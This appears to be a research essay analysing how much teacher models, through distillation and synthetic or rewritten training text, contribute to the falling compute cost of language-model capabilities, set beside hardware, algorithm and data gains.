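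Some direct evidence suggests that an open-weight teacher can be a good substitute for a closed one. *Probing to Refine* (2026) describes a method for training small models on a teacher's explanations, originally with Google's closed Gemini 1.5 Pro as the teacher. It reports that when the open-weight Llama 3 70B replaced Gemini, the students' scores typically stayed within 1–2% of the originals. But Llama 3 was only slightly weaker than Gemini on the hard reasoning tasks and competitive on others, so the swap doesn't show what happens when the closed teacher is far ahead. For routine work such as cleaning up data, many different models would do, according to Interconnects, although one tends to be best.

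Developers can also make their own teachers. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists both self-distillation and learning from a larger teacher among the methods in this year's frontier training recipes.

These four situations could give very different shares for the same capability. The teacher effects below are invented, and each share is of a 1,000-fold fall:

| Situation | Question it answers | Teacher effect | Share |
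|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher ever existed | How much did the past decline owe to teachers? | 30× | 49% |
| Access to closed models ends today | What would followers lose a year from now? | 2× | 10% |
| Teachers stay at last year's level | Do followers need the frontier to keep moving? | 1.5× | 6% |
| Only open-weight or self-made teachers | Do followers need other companies' closed models? | 3× | 16% |

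The choice of substitute matters even within one small experiment. *The Distillation Game* (2026) compares three versions of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model: one with no further training, one trained on questions and final answers, and one trained on reasoning traces from a commercial model. On GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, they scored 0.8%, 3.4% and 52–55% (depending on the teacher). On MATH, which contains competition problems, they scored 1.0%, 11.3% and 12–16%.

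Training on the teachers' solutions raised accuracy on both tests compared with no training. Compared with training on plain answers, it raised accuracy by about 50 points on GSM8K but only 1 to 5 points on MATH. Solutions written by people would have been a tougher comparison still, because they also include reasoning. The starting scores are so low that some of the improvement may come from learning how to present an answer. We also can't convert these accuracy differences into the teachers' effect on cost without knowing how much extra compute would have raised the untaught student's score by the same amount.

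### Who pays for the teacher

The teacher effect also depends on whose compute we count. Busbridge and colleagues approximate the compute for a distilled model with a formula that amounts to:

total compute = student's training + a × (running the teacher) + b × (training the teacher)

The weights a and b lie between 0 and 1. Both are 0 if somebody else has already trained the teacher and stored its probabilities. If the developer has to run an existing teacher, a is 1. If it also has to train the teacher for a single student, b is also 1. If the teacher serves a hundred students, b could be 1/100 for each.

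Suppose a student has 10 billion parameters and trains on 1 trillion tokens, and its teacher has 100 billion parameters and trained on 10 trillion tokens. Training a model takes about six operations per parameter per token, and running it takes about two. Training the student then takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, running the teacher on the student's text takes 2 × 10²³, and training the teacher took 6 × 10²⁴. Suppose also that a developer without a teacher would need 3 × 10²³ FLOP to reach the same capability.

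| What we charge to the student | Total compute (FLOP) | Teacher effect |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own training | 6 × 10²² | 5× |
| Also running the teacher | 2.6 × 10²³ | 1.2× |
| Also a hundredth of the teacher's training | 3.2 × 10²³ | 0.9× |
| Also all of the teacher's training | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.05× |

An effect below 1 means training without a teacher would have been cheaper. The same student can therefore appear to cost a fifth as much as one trained without a teacher, or twenty times as much.

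Running the teacher takes a lot of compute here because it has to process every token of the student's pretraining text. Fine-tuning on a teacher's written answers takes far fewer tokens. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token. By the same rule of thumb, generating them would take about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training R1. With this kind of distillation, the result of the comparison depends almost entirely on how we count the compute used to train the teacher.

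A forecast of what followers can do should leave out the cost of training the teacher, because that money is already spent. A company that trains its own teacher has to count at least part of that cost, unless it would have built the model anyway to sell to customers. The full cost is also ambiguous, because developers use a lot of compute on experiments before the final run. Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Including the experiments would make a teacher much more expensive, but many of those experiments would also have contributed to other models.

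Compute doesn't include some costs. A developer who replaces a teacher with paid experts may need no extra operations, so the teacher effect would be 1× even if the experts cost millions of dollars. Customers of a closed model pay the provider's price, which may be well above the cost of the computation. To estimate the effect in money, we would have to add the cost of obtaining training data to p × F, both with and without the teacher.

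### The ideal experiment

A researcher with an unlimited budget could measure the teacher effect by training pairs of student models that have the same design and start from the same raw text. One student in each pair would learn from a frontier model, and the other would get the best substitute available for the same money, such as answers from paid experts. The researcher could also train students with a year-old or open-weight teacher to cover other situations a follower might face.

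The researcher would train students with and without a teacher, using several amounts of compute for each, and plot capability against compute. The teacher effect is how much more compute the student without a teacher needs to reach a given score, which is the horizontal distance between the two curves. An experiment at a single scale usually shows only the vertical distance, or how much higher one student scores.

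The comparison also needs to cover several dates, because a single date shows only how large the teacher effect is, not whether it is growing. The researcher could recreate earlier years by combining the methods, data and teachers of the time. Open-weight teachers would still be available, but companies may have withdrawn the closed ones. Testing old and new methods with both old and new teachers would also supply the missing combinations needed to calculate a Shapley value.

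Each version needs its own tuning, since settings that suit a student with a teacher may hurt one without. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of eleven model sizes, separately for each network design. Removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, improved an LSTM's loss from 6.5 with the published settings to 5.9. Keeping those settings would have made the transformer look like a bigger advance than it was.

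The tests should be new, private and varied. Epoch AI looked at the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 and found an apparent reduction in pretraining compute that was several-fold on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and several orders of magnitude on MATH. Training on a teacher's answers may prepare a student for particular benchmarks without making it equally capable elsewhere, so a teacher effect measured on a single test could be badly misleading.

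Finally, the researcher would have to know where all the training data came from. If the student without a teacher trained on web pages full of chatbot answers, the experiment would underestimate the teacher effect. Text from before late 2022 would largely avoid the problem, but it would leave out recent facts and code, so both students would have to use the older text.

Comparing four kinds of teacher (including none) at three scales and three dates would require 36 training runs, not counting any for tuning. If each of the twelve runs at the largest scale took as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, together they would need about 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than Epoch AI's speculative estimate for OpenAI's o1. Small runs would need far less compute, but they can replace large ones only if the teacher effect is the same at every scale.

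## How much progress happens without a teacher, and does it depend on scale?

Several causes of falling costs don't depend on teachers, and researchers have measured some of them directly, at least for small models. Cheaper chips lower the cost of every training run. Better training methods can reduce the number of operations a run needs, but some work much better at large scale, which limits how much they help a developer trying to reproduce an old capability cheaply.

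### Cheaper operations

The number of operations a dollar buys has risen about 30% a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Steven Byrnes quotes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. At that rate, the price of an operation halves in a little over two and a half years and falls to about a sixth of its original level in seven years.

Comparing individual chips can give a faster rate. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) compares a Google TPU v3, which cost $8 an hour to rent in 2019 and could perform up to 420 trillion operations a second, with an Nvidia H100, which cost $3.44 an hour in 2024 and could perform up to 1,979 trillion. Operations per dollar rose 11-fold in five years, or about 60% a year. However, the H100 reaches that speed only with 8-bit numbers or with a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. In ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the basis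 for the TPU figure, the H100 is about half as fast, and the yearly gain drops to about 40%.

Even the faster rate is well below most estimates of how quickly the required compute is falling. If compute for a fixed capability falls 10× a year and operations per dollar rise 30%, the cost falls 13× a year, and hardware accounts for about 10% of that drop on a log scale. If compute falls only 3× a year, hardware accounts for 19%.

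### Reproducing GPT-2 for the price of a dinner

The best-documented case of a language model becoming cheaper to train is GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), estimates that training took a week on 32 TPU v3 units and cost about $43,000. In January 2026 Karpathy's small open-source training program, nanochat, produced a model that beat GPT-2 on CORE, a set of 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. That model took 3.04 hours to train on eight H100s and cost about $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5× a year.

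In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy credits hardware, software, algorithms and data without dividing the credit between them. Byrnes suggests a division, but calls it only plausible and did not check it in detail. The last column converts this guess into shares on a log scale:

| Cause | Byrnes's guess | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 25% |
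| Optimisation, such as keeping the chips busier | 2.5× | 14% |
| Better data | 8× | 33% |

We can partly check the guess by counting operations. The nanochat run took 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, according to a copy of the project's leaderboard guide hosted by Mintlify. GPT-2's total is less certain because OpenAI did not report how many times the model went through its training text. Gundlach assumes ten passes, which gives about 10²¹ FLOP, while Epoch AI assumes twenty in its database, which gives twice as much. Nanochat therefore used 22 to 44 times fewer operations, and each dollar bought 13 to 27 times more of them. Byrnes's figures for algorithms and data multiply to 40×, and those for hardware and optimisation to 15×, so the guess is consistent with the higher estimate for GPT-2. The check doesn't show how to divide the 40× between algorithms and data.

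GPT-2 and nanochat learned from very different text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas nanochat used FineWeb-Edu, which was filtered by a classifier trained on a language model's ratings. Karpathy had already reproduced GPT-2 in 2024 for $672. Using FineWeb-Edu, he matched its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, with under 30 billion tokens, compared with the roughly 100 billion GPT-2 had processed. Matching the smallest version of GPT-2 took around a tenth of the original's tokens.

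Gundlach doubts that better text explains all of this, because OpenAI had reused a small collection many times and could have saved compute by gathering more text of the same kind. Gundlach estimates the gain from quality, with the amount of data held fixed, at around 2× to 4×. The HellaSwag results may also overstate FineWeb-Edu's quality if its educational pages resemble the benchmark's questions.

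Training nanochat has become faster since January. The project's leaderboard, as copied in a fork, shows that two changes to the training method cut the time by 9% in a week, from 3.04 to 2.76 hours. In March, a switch to ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia, cut it by another 27%, to 2.02 hours. RepoPilot lists a still faster run of 1.65 hours on 14 March 2026. At the same $24 an hour for the eight chips, that run would cost about $40, less than a thousandth of what GPT-2 cost.

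The leaderboard lists "autoresearch", apparently an automated search for better settings, as the source of the last two improvements. If a frontier model ran the search, it helped lower the cost without teaching the student, and removing the teacher from the training recipe would not undo that help.

### A contest with fixed text

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest in which all entrants train on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. They try to reach a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight H100s. In the main track, their models can use about 124 million parameters for each token, as many as the smallest GPT-2. FineWeb may contain some chatbot text, but the first entry used the same data, so neither better text nor a teacher's answers can explain the later gains.

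Karpathy's starting point in early 2024 took 45 minutes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes how contestants cut this to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds that autumn. Most records since 2025 have saved only a few per cent, through changes such as a smaller batch of text at each step or a newer version of the software library. On 28 October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported cutting the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, a larger proportional improvement than all the others since the start of 2025 combined. Brunborg's method retrieves information about short runs of tokens and gives it to the model as hints about what comes next.

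Before Brunborg's record, Gundlach had estimated from the contest that algorithms at this scale improve by about 1.6× a year. Gundlach treated the starting recipe as roughly equivalent to OpenAI's in 2019, so the estimate spreads a gain of about 30× over seven years, although contestants achieved it in about two. Almost all the saving came from using fewer operations. Faster software contributed only about 1.1×, probably because the starting code was already highly optimised. Counting Brunborg's record in the same way, but by time instead of operations, would raise the yearly rate to about 2.4×.

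A similar rate appeared in image recognition before anyone could train on a chatbot's answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite Hernandez and Brown (2020), who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019. That is about 1.7× a year.

It is less clear how much of the speedrun's progress would carry over to larger models. Gains have been only slightly smaller in the contest's track for medium-sized models, but the contest's founder has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to scale. Contestants also optimise for one loss target on one collection of text, and a lower loss does not necessarily mean better answers. But at least one speedrun tool has found wider use. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) noted that Muon, an optimiser that contestants rely on, was starting to displace the standard one.

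### Better recipes against better text

Millidge mainly argues that most of what analysts measure as algorithmic progress comes from data. Epoch AI illustrates why this is plausible by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency improved 10× a year, the newer model would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. Over the same period, developers replaced raw web text with heavily processed and often synthetic text, and spent enormous sums on data. Surge AI, a data supplier, had more than $1 billion in revenue.

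Patel and Han (2026) tested the argument by experiment in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Coming from Data*. They chose one public training recipe and one public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText (a copy of the Reddit-linked pages used to train GPT-2) to UltraFineWeb. They trained models on combinations of recipe and collection, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, and compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

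At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text cut the compute needed for a given score by 12.0×, while the newest recipe cut it by 3.7×. These gains overlap, like those in the last section's examples. They multiply to 44×, but the joint improvement that Patel and Han report, 1.57× a year, comes to only about 15× over six years. Patel and Han tuned the recipes less than a large developer would, so the 3.7× is more uncertain than its error bars indicate.

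The 12× is the most important number here for isolating the effect of teachers, because most of the collections were selected from the same crawl of the web. Developers had extracted the text more cleanly and trained classifiers to pick the most useful pages, but Patel and Han did not test synthetic data or answers from experts. Data can therefore improve a great deal without a teacher writing any of it. A model may still have helped choose the pages, as with FineWeb-Edu, so the 12× may include some effect from teachers.

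The effect may be smaller for large models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model benefits from carefully selected text because it has little spare capacity, while a large one can absorb plenty of mediocre text and needs the volume. Filtering too strictly would force the large model's developer to repeat the same text dozens of times. Patel and Han also think the main value of better recipes was to make larger runs possible by preventing instability and memory shortages, a benefit that experiments on small models can't measure.

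### The value of individual inventions

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account, one invention at a time, for the roughly 22,000-fold gain in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023 that Ho and colleagues had estimated from published models. They started with a 3.6-million-parameter transformer, swapped individual components for alternatives, and measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose that loss because it was the lowest that all the versions could reach.

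| Component | Older choice | Newer choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function, which transforms signals inside each layer | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44× |
| Normalisation, which keeps values in a stable range | After each block | Before each block | 1.87× |
| Optimiser, which adjusts the parameters | SGD | AdamW | 1.67× |
| Schedule for the size of the adjustments | Several compared | Several compared | Under 1.05× |

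No single change saved half the compute, and together the changes saved less than the separate results implied. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes together to make a "Retro" transformer, they expected the compute needed to rise 3.55×, but it rose only 1.33×. They suggest that an old part can perform worse in a modern design than it did in its original one. The same effect explains the shortfall mentioned earlier, in which all the improvements since the older LSTM design gave a combined gain of 7.9× instead of 21.7×.

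Some improvements were too hard to test on tiny models, so Gundlach and colleagues took rough values for them from other studies. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, may save 2×, better data up to 3× and better tokenizers about 1.6×. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9× gives a total of about 76×, which is still hundreds of times smaller than 22,000×.

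### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing gain comes from changes that save more compute in larger runs. To test this, they trained LSTMs, modern transformers and Retro transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. For each design, they fitted the formula:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no amount of training would remove. The exponent α sets how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the Retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

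The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute because their exponents differ. An LSTM needed 7.9× as much compute as a modern transformer to bring the removable part of the loss down to 3.4, and 29× as much to bring it down to 2.5. The fitted exponents imply that this ratio grows about 2.4-fold each time the transformer's compute rises tenfold. By contrast, the modern and Retro transformers had nearly the same exponent, so the four changes between them save about the same proportion of compute at any size tested.

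The other change that matters more at scale is a correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers should increase the model and the text about equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect of this correction from the two published rules, without training models to measure it. With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, and Chinchilla's gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. A developer following Chinchilla's rule could match the loss of the Kaplan model with 3.7× less compute. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the same calculation gives almost no reduction, which may be one reason nobody noticed the error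 sooner.

Extending the results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute they associate with a typical notable model in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct a total gain of about 3,360×:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the gain on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, trained by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the smaller changes | 2.6× | 12% |

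Two changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The total gain is about 2.1× a year, compared with Ho and colleagues' figure of close to 3×, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Some summaries of the study, including Epoch AI's, give a gain of more than 20,000× at 10²³ FLOP, but that figure comes from an earlier version of the study.

The measured rate of progress then depends on the baseline, as in the earlier LSTM example. If developers built ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers and invented nothing new, their efficiency would appear to rise 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that growing budgets, rather than a steady supply of inventions, may have produced much of the measured progress.

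### How far the small experiments reach

The 3,360× total is an extrapolation. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs used less than about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend by around five orders of magnitude. Over that range, small errors in the exponents cause large errors in the total. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain, so their dominance is more certain than the total.

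Tuning is another weakness of the comparison, because researchers have spent years finding good settings for large transformers and far less time on LSTMs. If better settings exist for large LSTMs, the true gap is smaller. Similarly, many researchers believed that SGD was much worse than Adam for training transformers, until one study nearly closed the gap with the right settings.

Earlier studies by Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022), both cited by Gundlach and colleagues, found that design changes mostly left scaling exponents unchanged. If that were true of the transformer, its advantage would be the same for small and large runs. But Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that transformers trained on speech improved more steeply with scale than LSTMs. These findings are compatible if most changes are scale-independent and the move to transformers is one of a few exceptions,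 which is what Gundlach and colleagues found in their own experiments.

The list of inventions is also short. Byrnes points out that it omits methods for handling long texts, such as those that reduce the memory a model needs, and thinks these should account for some of the measured progress. Byrnes still reaches a similar conclusion about the core algorithms, guessing that everything since 2018 apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction has saved less than 10×.

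For our purposes, Gundlach and colleagues' most serious omissions are data and post-training. They ran no experiments on either, and their reconstruction ends in 2023, before reasoning models. They cite a comparison of text collections in which most older ones were within 3× of each other in efficiency, although the researchers who made it claimed a 10× gain for their own new collection. Epoch AI notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily than gains that depend on scale.

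### What is left for a follower

An improvement in the historical record doesn't make a capability cheaper to match if the first model to reach that capability already used it. The transformer may be responsible for 72% of the reconstructed gain since 2012, but GPT-3 was already a transformer in 2020, so switching to transformers did nothing to make GPT-3's capabilities cheaper afterwards.

The Chinchilla correction did help developers who later matched GPT-3. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. By the Chinchilla formula, a model with a better balance of parameters and tokens could have reached the same loss with a third of that. Mosaic claimed to have matched GPT-3 two years later at a tenth of the price, which would mean a fivefold fall in operations if chip prices had halved. On those assumptions, the correction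 alone would explain about two-thirds of the fall in operations on a log scale, without any teacher. But a developer matching a model from 2024 gains nothing from the correction, because that model's makers already knew the right balance.

Followers also lose some of the benefit of methods that work best at large scale as their runs shrink. Suppose a method invented after a capability first appeared cuts compute by 10× at 10²⁵ FLOP but only 2× at 10²³ FLOP. A developer reproducing the capability with the smaller amount of compute gets a saving closer to 2×. Methods that work equally well at every scale keep their full benefit, but Gundlach and colleagues found their gains to be modest. Careful data selection may help followers more than frontier developers, if Patel and Han are right that small models depend on it most.

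A teacher may help smaller models get around this limit. A large training run gets the full benefit of methods that work best at scale, and a smaller student can then learn from the resulting model's outputs. No experiment described here tests this, but it is one reason to expect teachers to matter more at the trailing edge than at the frontier.

As an illustration, if the speedrun's 1.6× a year for algorithms and Patel and Han's 1.5× a year for web text multiply fully, teacher-free improvements give 2.4× a year. They could leave any progress beyond that rate unexplained.

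| Assumed yearly fall in compute | Left after 2.4× from algorithms and web text | Share of the fall left on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2×, the low end of Epoch AI's interval | Nothing | 0% |
| 3×, Ho and colleagues' figure for pretraining | 1.25× | 20% |
| 10×, Epoch AI's best guess | 4.2× | 62% |
| 16×, Scher's median | 6.7× | 68% |

These rates come from different years, tests and model sizes, so the shares are very rough. If algorithms and text overlap as much as they did in Patel and Han's experiment, together they give less than 2.4× and leave more unexplained. Larger savings at the scale of recent models would leave less unexplained.

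Teachers can account for only part of what remains. Like Scher's estimate, it also includes gains from post-training and reasoning that may not have needed a teacher. These causes are hard to separate. Millidge, for example, regards the success of reinforcement learning as partly a data breakthrough, because it worked only once models sometimes succeeded by themselves. A developer could have reached that point with human-written solutions, a teacher's reasoning traces or both, and the total fall in compute would look the same.

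## What happens when the teacher is removed from pretraining?

In pretraining, researchers can avoid this ambiguity by training the same small model with and without a teacher, keeping everything else the same. They have done this with small models that learn from a teacher's probabilities and with ones that learn from text a model has written or rewritten. A teacher usually helps, but it rarely has to be strong.

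### One student and 24 teachers

Lu and Liu trained 24 teachers, in four sizes from 0.7 billion to 8 billion parameters, on six amounts of text from 10 billion to 300 billion tokens. Their main student had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. For the baseline, they removed the teacher but kept the same text, order and random seed, so any difference in the result should come from the teacher's signal.

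With a teacher, the student minimised the mixed loss from the first section, where the weight α sets how much it learns by imitating the teacher. Lu and Liu tried six values of α from 0.2 to 1 for each teacher and reported the best.

They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 12 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. They tested the student on unseen pages from FineWeb-Edu, on 11 other collections of text (including code, law and medicine), and on 15 multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the improvement over the baseline for a few of the teachers:

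| Teacher | Perplexity on FineWeb-Edu | Perplexity on other text | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B parameters, 30B tokens | −1.2% | −0.5% | +1.3% |
| 1.7B, 50B (same as the student) | +1.0% | +3.5% | +1.5% |
| 1.7B, 300B | +3.3% | +7.6% | +4.3% |
| 3.8B, 300B | +4.3% | +7.4% | +3.5% |
| 8B, 30B | +3.2% | +5.4% | +4.3% |
| 8B, 300B | +4.0% | +7.2% | +2.8% |

A teacher with the same size and amount of training as the student improved all three results. Even the weakest teacher in the table raised benchmark accuracy a little, though it made perplexity worse.

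A stronger teacher did not always help more. With the three teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the gain in benchmark accuracy fell from 4.3% to 2.8% as the teacher grew from 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. But these gains are relative, and 4.3% is less than two percentage points of accuracy. Two 3.8-billion-parameter models that Lu and Liu trained without a teacher, on equal amounts of text but with different random seeds, scored 42.9% and 42.2%. That is a relative difference of 1.7%, as large as the one between the best and worst of the three teachers. When Lu and Liu picked a single α for each teacher instead of the best one for each kind of test, the three gains were 3.2%, 2.8% and 2.8%. These results are better evidence that making the teacher stronger stops helping than that it does harm.

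Lu and Liu also looked at where the improvement comes from by checking whether the true next token was among the ten most likely predictions of the teacher and of the baseline student. The teacher made almost no difference on the roughly 68% of tokens that were on both lists. The student's perplexity improved by 30–40% on the 2–5% of tokens that were only on the teacher's list, but got worse by 55–65% on the 2–4% that were only on the baseline's. A student therefore learns its teacher's mistakes as well as its knowledge, which is why it helps to keep some weight on the true text. With the weakest teacher and no weight on the true text, perplexity on FineWeb-Edu was 69% worse than the baseline.

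### What the gains are worth in compute

We can convert a better score into a saving by estimating how much longer the student would have to train without a teacher to match it. The best improvement on FineWeb-Edu, 4.3%, lowers perplexity from 12.2 to about 11.7. Without a teacher, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 11.5 after 80 billion tokens, so it would have reached 11.7 after roughly 70 billion. The student with a teacher needed 50 billion, so the teacher reduced the data needed by a factor of about 1.4. The model is the same size in both cases, so training compute falls by the same factor.

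The same method gives somewhat larger savings on the other tests:

| Test | Student without a teacher | Student with the best teacher | Tokens needed to match it without a teacher | Teacher effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on FineWeb-Edu | 12.2 | 11.7 | 70 billion | 1.4× |
| Perplexity on other text | 15.7 | 14.3 | 85 billion | 1.7× |
| Benchmark accuracy | 40.1% | 41.8% | 80 billion | 1.6× |

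The last three columns are rough calculations from Lu and Liu's results, not figures they report. The calculations rely on a few widely spaced runs, and the last two rows apply an average percentage gain to an average score, which is an approximation. The benchmark row is the least certain, because accuracy without a teacher was 41.9% at both 80 billion and 100 billion tokens. Each row uses the teacher that did best on that test. If a tenfold fall in compute started from training without teachers, savings of 1.4× to 1.7× would explain 15% to 23% of it on a log scale.

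These figures don't include the teacher's computation. The 3.8-billion-parameter teacher behind the 4.3% gain takes about 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations to process the student's text, and training the student takes 5.1 × 10²⁰. A developer who has to do both would use less computation by training on 70 billion tokens without a teacher, which takes 7.1 × 10²⁰ operations.

### When ordinary training catches up

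The saving may also shrink as the student trains for longer. When Lu and Liu trained the teachers, the student and the baseline on 300 billion tokens each, the effect on FineWeb-Edu perplexity ranged from −0.8% to +0.9%, compared with −0.3% to +3.9% at 50 billion tokens each. The comparison is not quite fair, since the longer runs used only an α of 0.2 and strong teachers usually work better with a higher value. Benchmark accuracy still rose by up to 3.4%.

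Busbridge and colleagues studied this fading systematically. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of C4, a collection of web pages, and had the students learn only from the teachers' probabilities. They then fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss, usually to within about 1%:

L_student = L_teacher + g × (A / N^a + B / D^b)^c

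N is the number of parameters in the student, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and A, B, a, b and c are constants. The factor g measures how hard the teacher is to imitate:

g = L_teacher^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_teacher / (d × L_alone))^(1/f)]^(−c₁f)

L_alone is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training with the same size and number of tokens, and the remaining letters are positive constants. A better teacher has a lower L_teacher, which reduces the first term of the student's loss but increases g. Beyond some point the increase outweighs the reduction, and improving the teacher further raises the student's loss. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a similar limit on how strong a teacher can usefully be in post-training.

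In this formula, the teacher's size and training affect the student only through the teacher's loss. Lu and Liu found that this held for text like the training data, but not for other text or for benchmarks. In those cases, a smaller teacher trained on more text could be more useful than a larger one with a lower loss. A law fitted to loss on C4 may therefore not predict well which teacher produces the most capable student.

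The formula also explains why ordinary training catches up with distillation. As a distilled student gets bigger and trains for longer, the second term shrinks towards zero and the student's loss approaches the teacher's. A student trained on real text isn't limited by a teacher, and with enough data it approaches the best loss its size allows. A distilled student can do this only with an ideal teacher, so even a free teacher helps only up to a certain amount of compute.

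That threshold rises with the size of the student. A developer who trains a very small model on trillions of tokens to make it cheap to run is therefore more likely to have passed it than one who spends the same compute on a larger model. This means smaller runs don't always benefit more from a teacher, because using less compute makes a run less likely to reach the threshold, but using a smaller model lowers the threshold.

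Busbridge and colleagues say they should have expected ordinary training to work better when a developer has to train a teacher for just one student. Otherwise, an indirect method would beat training the student directly on the quantity they measure. Even running the teacher can take a lot of compute. For a student below about 3 billion parameters and a compute budget of 10²⁵ operations, the best plan uses about as much compute to run the teacher as to train the student.

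*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these results concern students that learn from existing text. They don't show what happens when a model writes the text itself.

### Text that a model has rewritten

Studies of synthetic data report the largest savings. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They had Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, rewrite some ordinary web pages as clear prose and others as questions and answers, and write textbook chapters from scratch.

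With large data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Models trained only on rewritten text learned no faster than those trained on web text, and models trained only on synthetic textbooks did notably worse. In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text was usually around 30%.

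The comparison favours the teacher, however, because the web text was unfiltered, and a developer without a teacher would normally select better pages first. In Patel and Han's experiments, described in the last section, six years of improvements in text collections saved 12× without any synthetic data, so filtering alone might achieve much of the 5–10×.

*BeyondWeb* (DatologyAI, 2025) has a similar problem. DatologyAI, which sells data curation, trained an 8-billion-parameter model partly on rewritten text. After 23.2 billion tokens, it matched a model trained on 180 billion tokens of a lightly filtered web collection, a 7.7-fold saving in training tokens. But DatologyAI rewrote pages from a carefully selected collection, so that figure includes the benefit of selection. The saving was 2.7-fold against Nemotron-Synth, an earlier synthetic collection from Nvidia that also started from selected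 pages.

DatologyAI also ran a cleaner test, in which a 1-billion-parameter student trained on 20 billion tokens. Training on 10 billion tokens of good web text twice gave an average accuracy of 45.5%. Replacing the second pass with rewritten versions of the same pages raised it to 49.2%. Both runs used the same underlying pages, so the 3.7-point gain came from the rewriting. We would need longer runs on the original pages to estimate how much more compute would match that gain.

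Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) show in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* how much the choice of web text matters. A 1.2-billion-parameter student scored 11.8 on their set of 12 benchmarks after training on highly rated pages from FineWeb. When they replaced half of the text with maths problems that a small model had made from the same kind of pages, the score rose to 15.3. A student trained on a different web collection, DCLM, scored 13.8 without any rewriting, so changing the web text alone achieved more than half of that gain. Their best rewritten text, which turned pages into tables with a question and answer, raised the score to 17.2, so a careful rewriting method can still add a lot.

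Some of these gains may come from training on text that resembles the tests. Niklaus and colleagues found that the table format raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test, by 18.7 points over DCLM but lowered the score on HellaSwag. They warn against mistaking text that looks like a benchmark for text that is better in general.

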